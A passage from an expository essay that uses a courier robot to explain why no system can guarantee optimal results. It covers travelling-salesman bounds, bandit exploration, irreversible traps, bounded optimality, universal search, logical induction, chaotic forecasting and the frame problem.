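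Suppose, for example, that the courier has four places to visit, arranged in a ring. The links between neighbouring places alternately take 3 and 4 minutes, and each diagonal link takes 6. A round uses two links at every place, and the two quickest links at each place add up to 7 minutes. Over four places that makes 28 minutes, but this counts each link twice, once at each end, so every round takes at least 14 minutes. Driving around the ring takes exactly 14, so we know it is the quickest round without having to time the others.

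Larger problems need better bounds. William Cook and colleagues at the University of Waterloo obtain them with linear programming, a technique for minimising a total subject to rules expressed as sums. The program gives each link a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means the tour uses it. The values of the links at each stop must add up to 2. This rule alone would allow two separate loops, so a second rule requires the values of the links between any group of stops and the rest to add up to at least 2.

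Every tour obeys these rules, but so do some combinations that use half of certain links. The smallest total the rules allow therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest tour, which makes it a lower bound. The team raises this bound by adding more rules that every tour obeys. They then split the problem, for example into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and calculate a bound for each part. If the bound for one part is at least the length of the best tour already found, they can discard that part.

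| Stops | Year solved | Parts searched | Processor time | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

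These results show that people can sometimes prove a solution is best even when the problem is far too large for exhaustive search. The courier, too, could have found its 44-minute round without comparing every order of stops.

But these results do not guarantee that the next set of stops can be solved in time. Cook's team changed its methods during the work and wondered whether the Korean search had been small by luck. A guarantee would need a time limit that holds for the hardest set of stops in the range. The Korean tour is also optimal only for the table of estimated walking times, so one closed street could make another tour shorter.

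A solver that runs out of time can still provide a weaker guarantee. If the courier has found a 50-minute round and a lower bound of 42 minutes, its round is at most 8 minutes longer than the best. *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (University of Waterloo, 2020) reports a tour that Cook and Helsgaun proved to be at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest possible. The tour is about 94 million light years long, so it exceeds the shortest by at most about 700 light years.

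Without a matching lower bound, even a long-standing record may not be the best solution. The University of Waterloo also keeps records for a tour of every registered populated place in the world. One record tour, about 7.5 million kilometres long, stood from February 2021 until October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata found one 44 metres shorter.

### A guarantee of coming close

An approximation guarantee ensures that, for any set of stops, the robot's round will take no longer than a fixed multiple of the best round's time. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found an efficient method that guarantees a round at most 3/2 times as long as the best one. This guarantee requires that every trip take the same time in both directions and that going directly never be slower than going through another stop.

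1. Find the quickest set of links that connects all the stops. Removing one link from the best round would leave the stops connected, so this set takes no longer than the best round.
2. Some stops now have an odd number of links. There is always an even number of these stops, so join them in pairs, choosing the pairs that take the least time in total.
3. Every stop now has an even number of links, so the robot can drive along each link once and return to the start. Whenever it would revisit a stop, it goes directly to the next new one, which takes no longer.

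The links added in the second step take at most half as long as the best round. Driving the best round but skipping every stop that does not need a partner takes no longer than driving all of it. The odd-numbered trips in this reduced round pair up the remaining stops in one way, and the even-numbered trips pair them up in another. The quicker of the two pairings takes at most half the total time. Adding this half to the time for the links from the first step gives the multiple of 3/2.

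If the courier's best round takes 44 minutes, the method guarantees a round of at most 66 minutes. The robot's 50-minute round would meet this guarantee, and the method often finds a round shorter than the guaranteed maximum.

Improving the guarantee has been very difficult. As of August 2026, *Metric TSP*, a page in an online collection of open problems, listed the best proven multiple as only slightly more than 10⁻³⁶ below 3/2. Guaranteeing any multiple below 123/122 is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always come within 0.8% of the best round. The star tour was proven to be much closer than that, but only for one particular set of stars and after a long calculation.

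### The cost of exploring

All these methods assume that the robot has the travel times. Without them, it has to try its options to find out how good they are, and some of those it tries will be worse than the best one. More computing power would not prevent this, because the robot can only get the missing information by measuring travel times in the building.

Suppose the courier robot can take each parcel to either of two hatches. Someone answers 60% of the time at one and 50% of the time at the other, but the robot does not know the two rates or which hatch is better. Always using the left hatch is the best choice if that one is better, but otherwise it leads to about 1,000 fewer successful deliveries in 10,000 tries than always using the right one.

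In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit for methods that perform well whichever option is better. Precisely, the expected loss of such a method, compared with always using the better option, must grow more slowly than any positive power of the number of tries, whatever the success rates are. For the two hatches, the expected loss of any such method over a large number of tries, n, is at least about

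(0.1 / D) × ln n, where D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

The 0.1 is the average loss each time the robot uses the worse hatch. D measures how quickly results from a 50% hatch distinguish it from a 60% hatch. If the robot tries the worse hatch m times, the probability that a 60% hatch would produce results that poor is roughly e^(−mD).

The robot cannot stop testing too early, because the hatch that looks worse might be slightly better. If the robot gave up the better hatch, its chance of success would be lower on nearly every later try. To keep this expected loss small over n tries, the probability of such a mistake has to fall to about 1/n. This requires m to be about ln n / D, or 451 tries of the worse hatch when n is 10,000. Each of these tries loses an average of 0.1 successful deliveries, for a total of about 45.

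This is the leading term of a formula for large n, so the exact minimum at 10,000 tries may differ somewhat. The loss is also small, since a robot that knew the better hatch would average 6,000 successes and one that had to learn would average about 5,955. Over a million tries the leading term rises only to about 68, so the average loss per try approaches zero. A learning robot can therefore guarantee that its long-run average will approach the best possible, but not that it will make the best choice on every try.

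### Choices the robot cannot undo

Exploring at the hatches does little harm because a bad try loses only one delivery. Suppose the robot then comes to two unmarked doors that lock behind anyone who goes through. One leads to a corridor where it can keep delivering parcels, and the other to a walled yard that it can never leave. The robot has no information about which door is which.

If the robot always chooses the left door, it ends up in the yard whenever the yard is on the left. If it chooses the left door with probability p, it succeeds with probability p when the yard is on the right and 1 − p when the yard is on the left, so its chance of success in the worse case is never more than one half. The robot learns which door is which by trying one, but by then the information is no longer useful. Unlike the loss at the hatches, the average loss per day does not shrink with time. The robot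 could refuse to choose, but then it gives up any deliveries it could have made in the corridor.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines what such traps imply for ideal agents. It considers agents that might face any computable environment, meaning one that a computer program could simulate. One modest standard for such an agent is Pareto optimality. A policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

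Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard. Any policy and a rival must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives reward forever after the first policy's action and none after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. This environment is like the two doors, with the yard behind whichever one the rival chooses. Even a courier that drives into the same wall all day is therefore Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't show whether a policy's behaviour is sensible.

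A stronger standard is to achieve the highest expected reward across environments, with each environment given a weight. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI meets this standard by definition, but its weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. For prediction, the choice of language adds only a limited total loss, because the predictor receives the same observations whatever it forecasts. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that chooses actions, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

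Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can give most of the weight to environments in which leaving the charging dock ends all reward forever. As long as AIXI expects even a little reward from staying in the dock, staying is optimal under those weights. It therefore never leaves, and never collects the evidence that leaving would have been safe.

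## Whether a system can guarantee the best use of its own resources

If the courier robot cannot be sure of finding the quickest round in time, it might still guarantee the best use of its time and computing power. Its round could then be slower than the best one, but no other way of using the same hardware would have done better. This guarantee is also difficult, because working out how to use a computer well takes computing time.

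### When to stop calculating

Suppose the courier improves its round while the parcels wait. Let the quality of a round run from 0, for the first round it finds, to 1, for the best. After t seconds of calculation the quality is 1 − e^(−t/10), and each second of delay costs 0.02 on the same scale. The net value of stopping at time t is

V(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t.

The robot should keep calculating as long as another second adds more than 0.02 to the quality. The rate of improvement, e^(−t/10)/10, falls to 0.02 when e^(−t/10) = 0.2, at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds. The quality is then 0.8, and subtracting 0.32 for the delay leaves a net value of 0.48. The robot should leave at that point, even though it could still improve its round.

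Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, also divides the value of a computation into the value of its answer and the loss from waiting for it. Horvitz argues that under time pressure a rough method can be worth more than a complete analysis, even if the rough method's answer is certain not to be the best. A method that took a minute to find the perfect round would have a net value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the courier would do better to leave at once with the first round it found.

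The best stopping time depends on the 10 in the formula, which describes how slowly the quality improves. If that number is really 40, the best time is 40 ln 1.25, or about 9 seconds, and the quality is only 0.2. If we call the number τ (tau), the best time is τ × ln(50/τ) whenever τ is below 50. If τ is 50 or more, the robot should not calculate at all.

| Robot stops after | Net value if τ = 10 | Net value if τ = 40 |
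|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0.413 | 0.021 |
| 12 seconds | 0.459 | 0.019 |
| 16 seconds | 0.478 | 0.010 |

No stopping rule is best for every τ, and the robot does not know τ for a new set of stops. It usually cannot measure the quality either, because that requires comparing its round with the best one. It could calculate for two seconds to see how fast its rounds improve, but if τ is 60, the delay reduces the net value by 0.04 and the improvement adds only about 0.03, so it should have left at once. But a robot that always leaves at once gives up a net value of 0.48 whenever τ is 10.

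### Deciding how to decide

If the robot calculates its own stopping time, it first has to decide how long to spend on that calculation. That decision also takes time, so it requires another decision about how long to spend on it, and so on without end. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) observes that in daily life people stop after finitely many levels, and that the difficulty is explaining why it is rational to stop there.

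Reasoning about how to reason is called metareasoning, and it can be harder than the original problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies an agent that must choose between planning further and acting. For the class of planning problems it considers, making this choice optimally takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem, although the extra computation grows only polynomially. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* considers an agent with several problems and an "anytime" algorithm for each, which always has an answer ready and improves it with more time. Finding the best way to divide the available time among the problems is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always does it.

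Sometimes it is better not to optimise. In the table, always stopping after 12 seconds loses at most 0.019 compared with the best stopping time. If the robot needed one second to work out the best time, it would lose 0.02 through the delay, more than it could gain. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) similarly concludes from more general models that the ideal amount of metareasoning is sometimes little or none. But someone outside the problem calculated the robot's losses here, and the robot could not have known them without doing some metareasoning itself.

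In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) showed that the idea of a best choice is coherent despite the regress. He continued the regress beyond every finite level to produce a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its own perceptions. In this model, the agent chooses the option it perceives as best, but nothing guarantees that this option is actually the best. For example, a courier that has never heard of the goods lift can choose the best route it perceives and still take a slow one.

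### When checking a solution makes it worse

Hansson and Mayer's robot mailman had eight hours for its whole day, but they also consider an ideal agent that has no time limit and prefers to use less computation, other things being equal. They argue that even this agent cannot guarantee the best solution once the computation it uses counts as part of the solution.

1. Suppose an algorithm always finds the best solution, counting both the route and the computation.
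2. It has to examine every step of the route it chooses, or it could not describe the route.
3. It must not examine anything else, because the same route with less computation would be a better solution.
4. But then it knows nothing about the other routes, so it cannot tell whether one of them is shorter.

For example, suppose the courier robot can reach a room by a left or a right corridor. Examining a corridor takes one second, and the robot must examine any corridor it uses. The left corridor takes 40 seconds to drive and the right one 50. The robot achieves the best total, 41 seconds, by examining only the left corridor and taking it. Examining both to compare them raises the total to 42 seconds. But if the robot examines only the left corridor, it cannot rule out that the right one would take 30 seconds.

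A faster computer does not remove this paradox as long as computation takes time. But the paradox relies on a very demanding standard, that the robot do as well as one that happened to look in the right place. Suppose instead that each corridor takes either 40 or 60 seconds, independently and with equal probability, and that the robot knows this. A good rule is to examine the left corridor, choose it if it takes 40 seconds, and otherwise examine the right one too and choose the quicker. This averages 46.5 seconds, compared with 47 for always examining both and 51 for examining only the left one and taking it.

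No rule averages less than 46.5 seconds. But when the left corridor takes 60 seconds and the right one 40, the robot needs 42 seconds, and a robot that began with the right corridor would have needed 41. A designer can therefore guarantee a rule with the best average time, but not the best result in each building.

### Bounded optimality

Philosophers have made a related move in response to the regress. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls it the "way of indirection": whether an action is rational depends on whether the deliberation behind it was. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, go further and evaluate whole programs. They reject three other standards for an intelligent machine:

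- Perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, which leaves no time to calculate it.
- Calculative rationality requires the system only to arrive eventually at what would have been the best action when it started. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality requires the best deliberation for each decision, and finding that deliberation may be harder than making the decision.

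Their own standard is bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well, on average, as any other program the same machine could run. In symbols, it is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M.

- M is the machine, including its speed and memory.
- L_M is the set of programs that M can run.
- **E** is a class of environments, each with a probability.
- V is the average score of program l, running on M, across those environments.
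- "argmax" means the program for which V is highest.

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score. The regress no longer arises, because a program's score already reflects any time it spends deciding how to deliberate. But we can know that a best program exists without knowing which one it is. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which one is best at chess.

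They do find the best program for a much simpler machine, an automated mail sorter. It reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program runs a list of recognisers in order. When the next letter arrives, the sorter follows the best recogniser that has finished.

Suppose there are three recognisers. A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the following 10 seconds.

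| Program | Calculation | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A, then C | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| B alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A, then B | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last two programs tie for the best score, and neither uses the most accurate recogniser. In a larger simulation, Russell and Subramanian used 40 recognisers whose accuracy rose with running time along the same kind of curve as in the stopping problem. At about six letters a minute on the same hardware, the best sequence of recognisers scored about 7% higher than the best single one.

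This guarantee is proven, but the designer does the optimising. The designer has to know how long each recogniser takes, how good it is and how often letters arrive, and the time spent finding the best sequence is not counted as part of the sorter's computing time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes this as moving the decision problem from the agent to its design, and notes that designing bounded-optimal agents is hard in general.

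The guarantee also depends on the class of environments. The designer calculated that "B alone" and "A, then B" were equally good, but if every letter actually arrives 4 seconds after the one before, "B alone" never finishes and scores 0, while "A, then B" still scores 0.2.

Small errors in the designer's figures have a limited effect on the score. Suppose a learning method produces recognisers within ε of the best possible quality, and estimates each one's quality to within ε_q. Russell and Subramanian prove that a sequence built from them scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the best, with a probability that depends on the number of training examples. For ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. Like the learning bounds for finite evidence, this result requires new letters to come from the same source as the training letters.

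### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for anything much more complicated than the mail sorter, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. Let V\*(l, M, n, **E**) be the worst score of program l in environments of complexity n, and let kM be the machine M made k times faster. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

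V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**).

In other words, on hard enough problems the program's only disadvantage is one that a faster machine could make up.

This version works when the designer does not know the deadline. The program runs the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a program designed for the true deadline would act after t seconds. One of the time limits is at least t but less than 2t. That limit and the earlier ones add up to less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes them all within t seconds.

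The user therefore needs a machine four times as fast to make up for not knowing the deadline, provided that each method in the series is the best for its own time limit. If the methods are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is larger, and the definition sets no upper limit on k.

### Search methods that are optimal up to a constant

Some algorithms need no designer to choose the right method, because they try every possible program. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised the best-known one for problems in which a proposed answer is easy to check, such as finding a round of at most 44 minutes. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. Levin search runs all programs side by side, giving a program of L bits a share 2⁻ᴸ of the total time, and checks whatever they output. If some program of L bits finds an answer, the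 search finds one in at most

2ᴸ × (that program's running time + the time to check its answer).

The factor 2ᴸ stays the same however large the building is, so the search time grows no faster than that of the best program. If P = NP, Levin search is already an efficient method for finding a 44-minute round whenever one exists. But for a program of only 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of text, the factor is 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If that program takes one second, the search could take about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

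Hutter's own algorithm avoids this multiplier and works even when answers are hard to check. It starts with a precise definition of the problem, which may be a slow program known to be correct, and divides its time among three processes.

- A tenth of the time goes on listing all possible proofs, in search of one showing that some other program always gives the same output within a stated time limit.
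- Another tenth goes on calculating those time limits for the problem at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, in bursts that double in length.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where t_p(x) is the proven time limit. Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of n × n numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. If a provably correct method that takes about n² log n steps exists, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovers the method.

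The constants c_p and d_p do not depend on x, but they are enormous. c_p is roughly 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, so a 1,000-bit proof makes it more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* remarks that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe, and suggests treating both searches as "academic exercises". It adds that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

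Both methods still guarantee that any answer they give is correct, because Levin search checks its answers and Hutter's algorithm runs only programs it has proved correct. Neither guarantees an answer by a given deadline. Hutter's method also does not help with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people ask a courier to do.

A problem may have no fastest program, even in theory. Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every program that solves the problem can be replaced by another program that solves it much faster. Hutter's result avoids this difficulty by considering only programs whose correctness and time limits can be proved.

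### Logical induction

A system that cannot finish a calculation in time might still assign sensible probabilities to the possible results. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a market-based standard for such probabilities. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and the system's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy and sell shares. If it prices a statement at 40 cents and its opposite at 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1, whichever is true.

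A system is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it adds possible traders to a mixture and sets prices at which the mixture as a whole can gain almost nothing.

Under this standard, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10%. The same approach would help with Lipman's box, which holds $200 unless the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1. If a 1 has a 10% probability, the box is worth $180 on average, so a person who cares only about the average should choose it over $100.

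However, these consequences hold only in the long run. A system could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that nobody can compute in advance how long to wait for reasonable prices.

1. Suppose a computable rule gives, for any statement and any margin ε, a day after which the statement's price always stays above 1 − ε if the statement is provable.
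2. Take any statement and run two searches together. One looks for a proof. The other looks for an ε and a later day on which the price is 1 − ε or less.
3. If the statement is provable, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a low price never does.
4. If it is not provable, its price approaches a limit below 1, so the search for a low price succeeds.
5. The two searches together would therefore decide whether any statement is provable. For a theory that can describe all computations, no algorithm can do this, so the rule cannot exist.

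The algorithm also has what Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal runtime", and nobody can direct it towards a question that matters now. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a particular task will need.

### Learning to make good decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and forecasts a reward. The agent also makes its own forecast. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

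- In the long run, its average forecast is not higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps forecasting more than the agent does, the agent keeps testing it, and goes on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the forecasts.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the option, pays the reward it forecast and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that does badly at first can bid again.

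Suppose that at every decision the agent can choose either a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If it cannot predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the 0.6 nearly every time. More generally, if every decision includes an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and an efficient method can identify both the option and that minimum, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums.

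This guarantee also allows any finite number of mistakes. An agent that received no reward from its first million decisions and 0.6 from each later one would average 0.594 after 100 million decisions, and its average would keep approaching 0.6. The theory considers only the reward from the current decision, so a courier that has locked itself in a walled yard can still meet both conditions, because none of its remaining options offers more reward than it receives.

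Oesterheld and colleagues believe that a theory of how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem "cannot exist". They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some growth rate of running time cannot itself run within that rate. It needs slightly more time, so it always uses more computation than the methods it is choosing between.

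### Sharing out time by priority

Wang's reasoning system, NARS, divides its processing time among tasks in proportion to their priorities, without trying to find the best use of its resources. If one task has a priority of 0.4 and another 0.8, the second gets twice as much time. Each task also has a durability, which sets how quickly its priority fades. If two tasks start with a priority of 1 and have durabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, their priorities fall to 0.4 and 0.8 over the same period. By Wang's formula, a task's expected total share of processing time is proportional to −u/ln d, where u is its starting priority and d its durability. The more durable of these two tasks therefore gets about four times as much time in all.

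NARS reports the best answer it has found so far, then usually keeps working on the question at a lower priority. It adjusts the priorities after every step of inference, using a rule that takes a small, roughly constant amount of time. It avoids the regress because it never calculates whether this rule is the best one. Wang argues that planning the use of time in advance depends on good forecasts of how each method will perform, and that an adaptive system often gets this information only after it starts work.

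By the standard of rationality in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2009), an intelligent system should choose, from the alternatives it has the resources to consider, the solution that its experience suggests is most likely to succeed. This is a weak requirement on its own, because a system that considered only one alternative would always meet it. How well NARS chooses depends mostly on the priorities that determine what it considers, and nobody has proved that they lead to good choices.

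Wang accepts that the system is less predictable, repeatable and reliable than an ordinary algorithm, and that it may answer one question well and a similar one badly. More time on a task should raise the confidence of the answer, but neither the processing time nor the final confidence is known until the processing ends.

### What a user can expect

Suppose a user gives each of these systems a suitable problem and needs the result in 16 seconds.

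| System | What the theory guarantees | What the user can count on after 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-optimal program | The highest average score of any program on that machine, if the designer described the environments correctly | That average score over many problems, but not a good result on this one |
| Levin search | An answer, if some program can find one, within a fixed multiple of that program's time | Any answer it has given is correct, but it may not have given one |
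| Hutter's algorithm | A correct answer within five times the best proven time limit, plus very large fixed costs | Any answer it has given is correct, but it may not have given one |
| Logical inductor | No efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk | Nothing about any particular probability |
| Boundedly rational inductive agent | A long-run average reward at least as high as an efficient method could secure | Nothing about this decision |
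| NARS | A hard problem will not paralyse the system | The best answer so far, if there is one |

Only the bounded-optimal program has a useful guarantee for a fixed deadline, and that guarantee is only as good as the designer's description of the environments. A post office with years of records on its letters could reasonably supply such a description. The courier's designer would have to assign probabilities to moves, blocked corridors and unusual requests in a building that keeps changing, and could not check whether the list was complete.

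## Why no system can foresee everything its actions will cause

With more experience of trolleys, the courier robot might have foreseen the cracked glass door, but it still would not have had full foresight. Some measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. An action has more effects than anyone can list, including people's responses to it. The robot's own later choices also affect the outcome, so it would have to predict those too.

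### Small errors that grow

Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.300, eight rounds give 0.800. Starting from 0.301, they give 0.056. The rule is exact and involves no randomness, but each round doubles any error in the starting number. After ten rounds, an error of 0.001 has grown as large as the whole range. A system with this property, sensitive dependence on initial conditions, is chaotic.

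Suppose a measurement has an error e₀, as a share of the full range, and errors double every T days. After t days the error is e₀ × 2^(t/T), so the forecast becomes useless after about

t = T × log₂(1/e₀) days.

If errors double every two days, a measurement accurate to one part in 1,000 allows a forecast about 20 days ahead, and one a thousand times more accurate allows about 40. A forecast for a year ahead would need an accuracy of about one part in 10⁵⁵. Even with perfect instruments, the computer has to round its numbers. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, which would allow a forecast about 106 days ahead.

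Weather is the best-known example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and extrapolated from there.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a worse possibility than errors doubling at a steady rate. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, so a misplaced gust soon alters a cloud, which later alters a storm. Suppose that measuring twice as finely extends a forecast by four days, doubling the detail again adds two days, then one, and so on. The gains would never total more than eight days, however good the instruments became. Conventional weather models, which calculate the physics step by step, show diminishing returns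 of this kind.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather six hours at a time. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this over longer and longer periods. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, and they cut the average forecast error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases where they adjusted the starting conditions using 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

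This method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict. At most, it shows that there are starting conditions from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month, and nobody yet knows how to find them in advance. The same adjustments reduced the day-four error of another neural network, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of them probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

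A follow-up study by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthened this suspicion. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions, so a good fit does not show whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%. Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that their 30-day result shows the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead, because some of it may be overfitting, or matching the accidents of particular cases.

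The slow growth of errors in AI weather models may also come from their training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the data leave out fast, small-scale motion, so the models learn its average effect on large weather systems without learning how quickly it magnifies errors. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that use time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps, which had learned from more detailed data, did so for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it.

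Ignoring detail can therefore improve a forecast. The courier robot can predict that the lobby will be crowded at nine o'clock, but not where each person will be standing. Full foresight would include those positions too. Chaos limits foresight only about effects that depend on a chaotic process. A parcel on a shelf, for example, will probably still be there in an hour. Over a long enough time, though, the weather alone affects a great many things.

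### Too many effects to list

In the 1960s John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to prove by logic that a plan would achieve its goal. They found that a program needed statements about what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, a difficulty known as the frame problem. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) gives the example of a plan to look up someone's number and telephone them. The proof needed an extra statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. McCarthy and Hayes noted that with n actions and m facts that might change, a program might need n × m such statements.

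If the courier has 50 actions and keeps track of 2,000 facts, it might need 100,000 such statements. One would be that opening a fire door does not move the accounts department.

An obvious remedy is to assume that facts stay the same unless something changes them. The logician Raymond Reiter published a compact version in 1991, with one rule for each fact. For a door, the rule is:

The door is open after an action if and only if the action opens it, or it was open before and the action does not close it.

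The courier robot now needs about 2,000 rules instead of 100,000, but each rule has to list everything that can change the fact it covers. If a strong draught can close the door and the rule leaves this out, the robot can prove that the door is open when it is shut.

An action's indirect effects are harder to derive than its direct ones, and deriving them is called the ramification problem. Suppose the robot props open a fire door so that it can carry crates through. If it assumes that nothing changes except the door, it will wrongly conclude that the corridor is still sealed against smoke. Given a general law that the corridor is sealed only if all its doors are shut, the robot can work out what any action on any door does to the seal. But somebody has to supply this law, as well as others for the heat that escapes, the alarm that sounds after two minutes and the visitor who wanders into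 an area that requires a pass.

Many effects also depend on combinations of circumstances. The open door lets smoke through only if there is a fire, and the amount of harm depends on who is upstairs and whether the other doors are shut. Thirty yes-or-no circumstances have more than a billion combinations. The robot does not have to check them all, because most make no difference, but it must identify the ones that do.

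The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without considering that the bomb will come too. The second tries to consider all the implications of its plan, and its bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third is designed to ignore irrelevant implications, but its bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of them to ignore.

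Today's language models learn about the effects of actions from text instead of relying on hand-written laws, so they can readily mention smoke when someone asks about propping open a fire door. This makes the frame problem much less of an obstacle in practice. But learning from text does not give a robot a complete list of the effects of its actions, and a robot that could keep listing possible effects would still have to stop and act.

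### When people respond

The sociologist Robert Merton examined why actions have effects that nobody intended in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He identified five causes, most of which apply to machines as well:

- **Ignorance.** The courier does not know that a cleaner uses the corridor in the afternoon. Merton noted that finding out takes time and effort, so it can be sensible to act without full knowledge.
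- **Error.** People often assume that an action which worked before will work again. The robot had left boxes beside the glass door many times without an accident.
- **Immediate interest.** Someone may want one result so much that they do not consider the others. A robot whose score depends only on punctual deliveries has a similar fault.
- **Basic values.** People may feel obliged to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth that then weakened the ethic.
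- **Public predictions.** Karl Marx predicted that workers would become poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Merton argued that this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent what it described.

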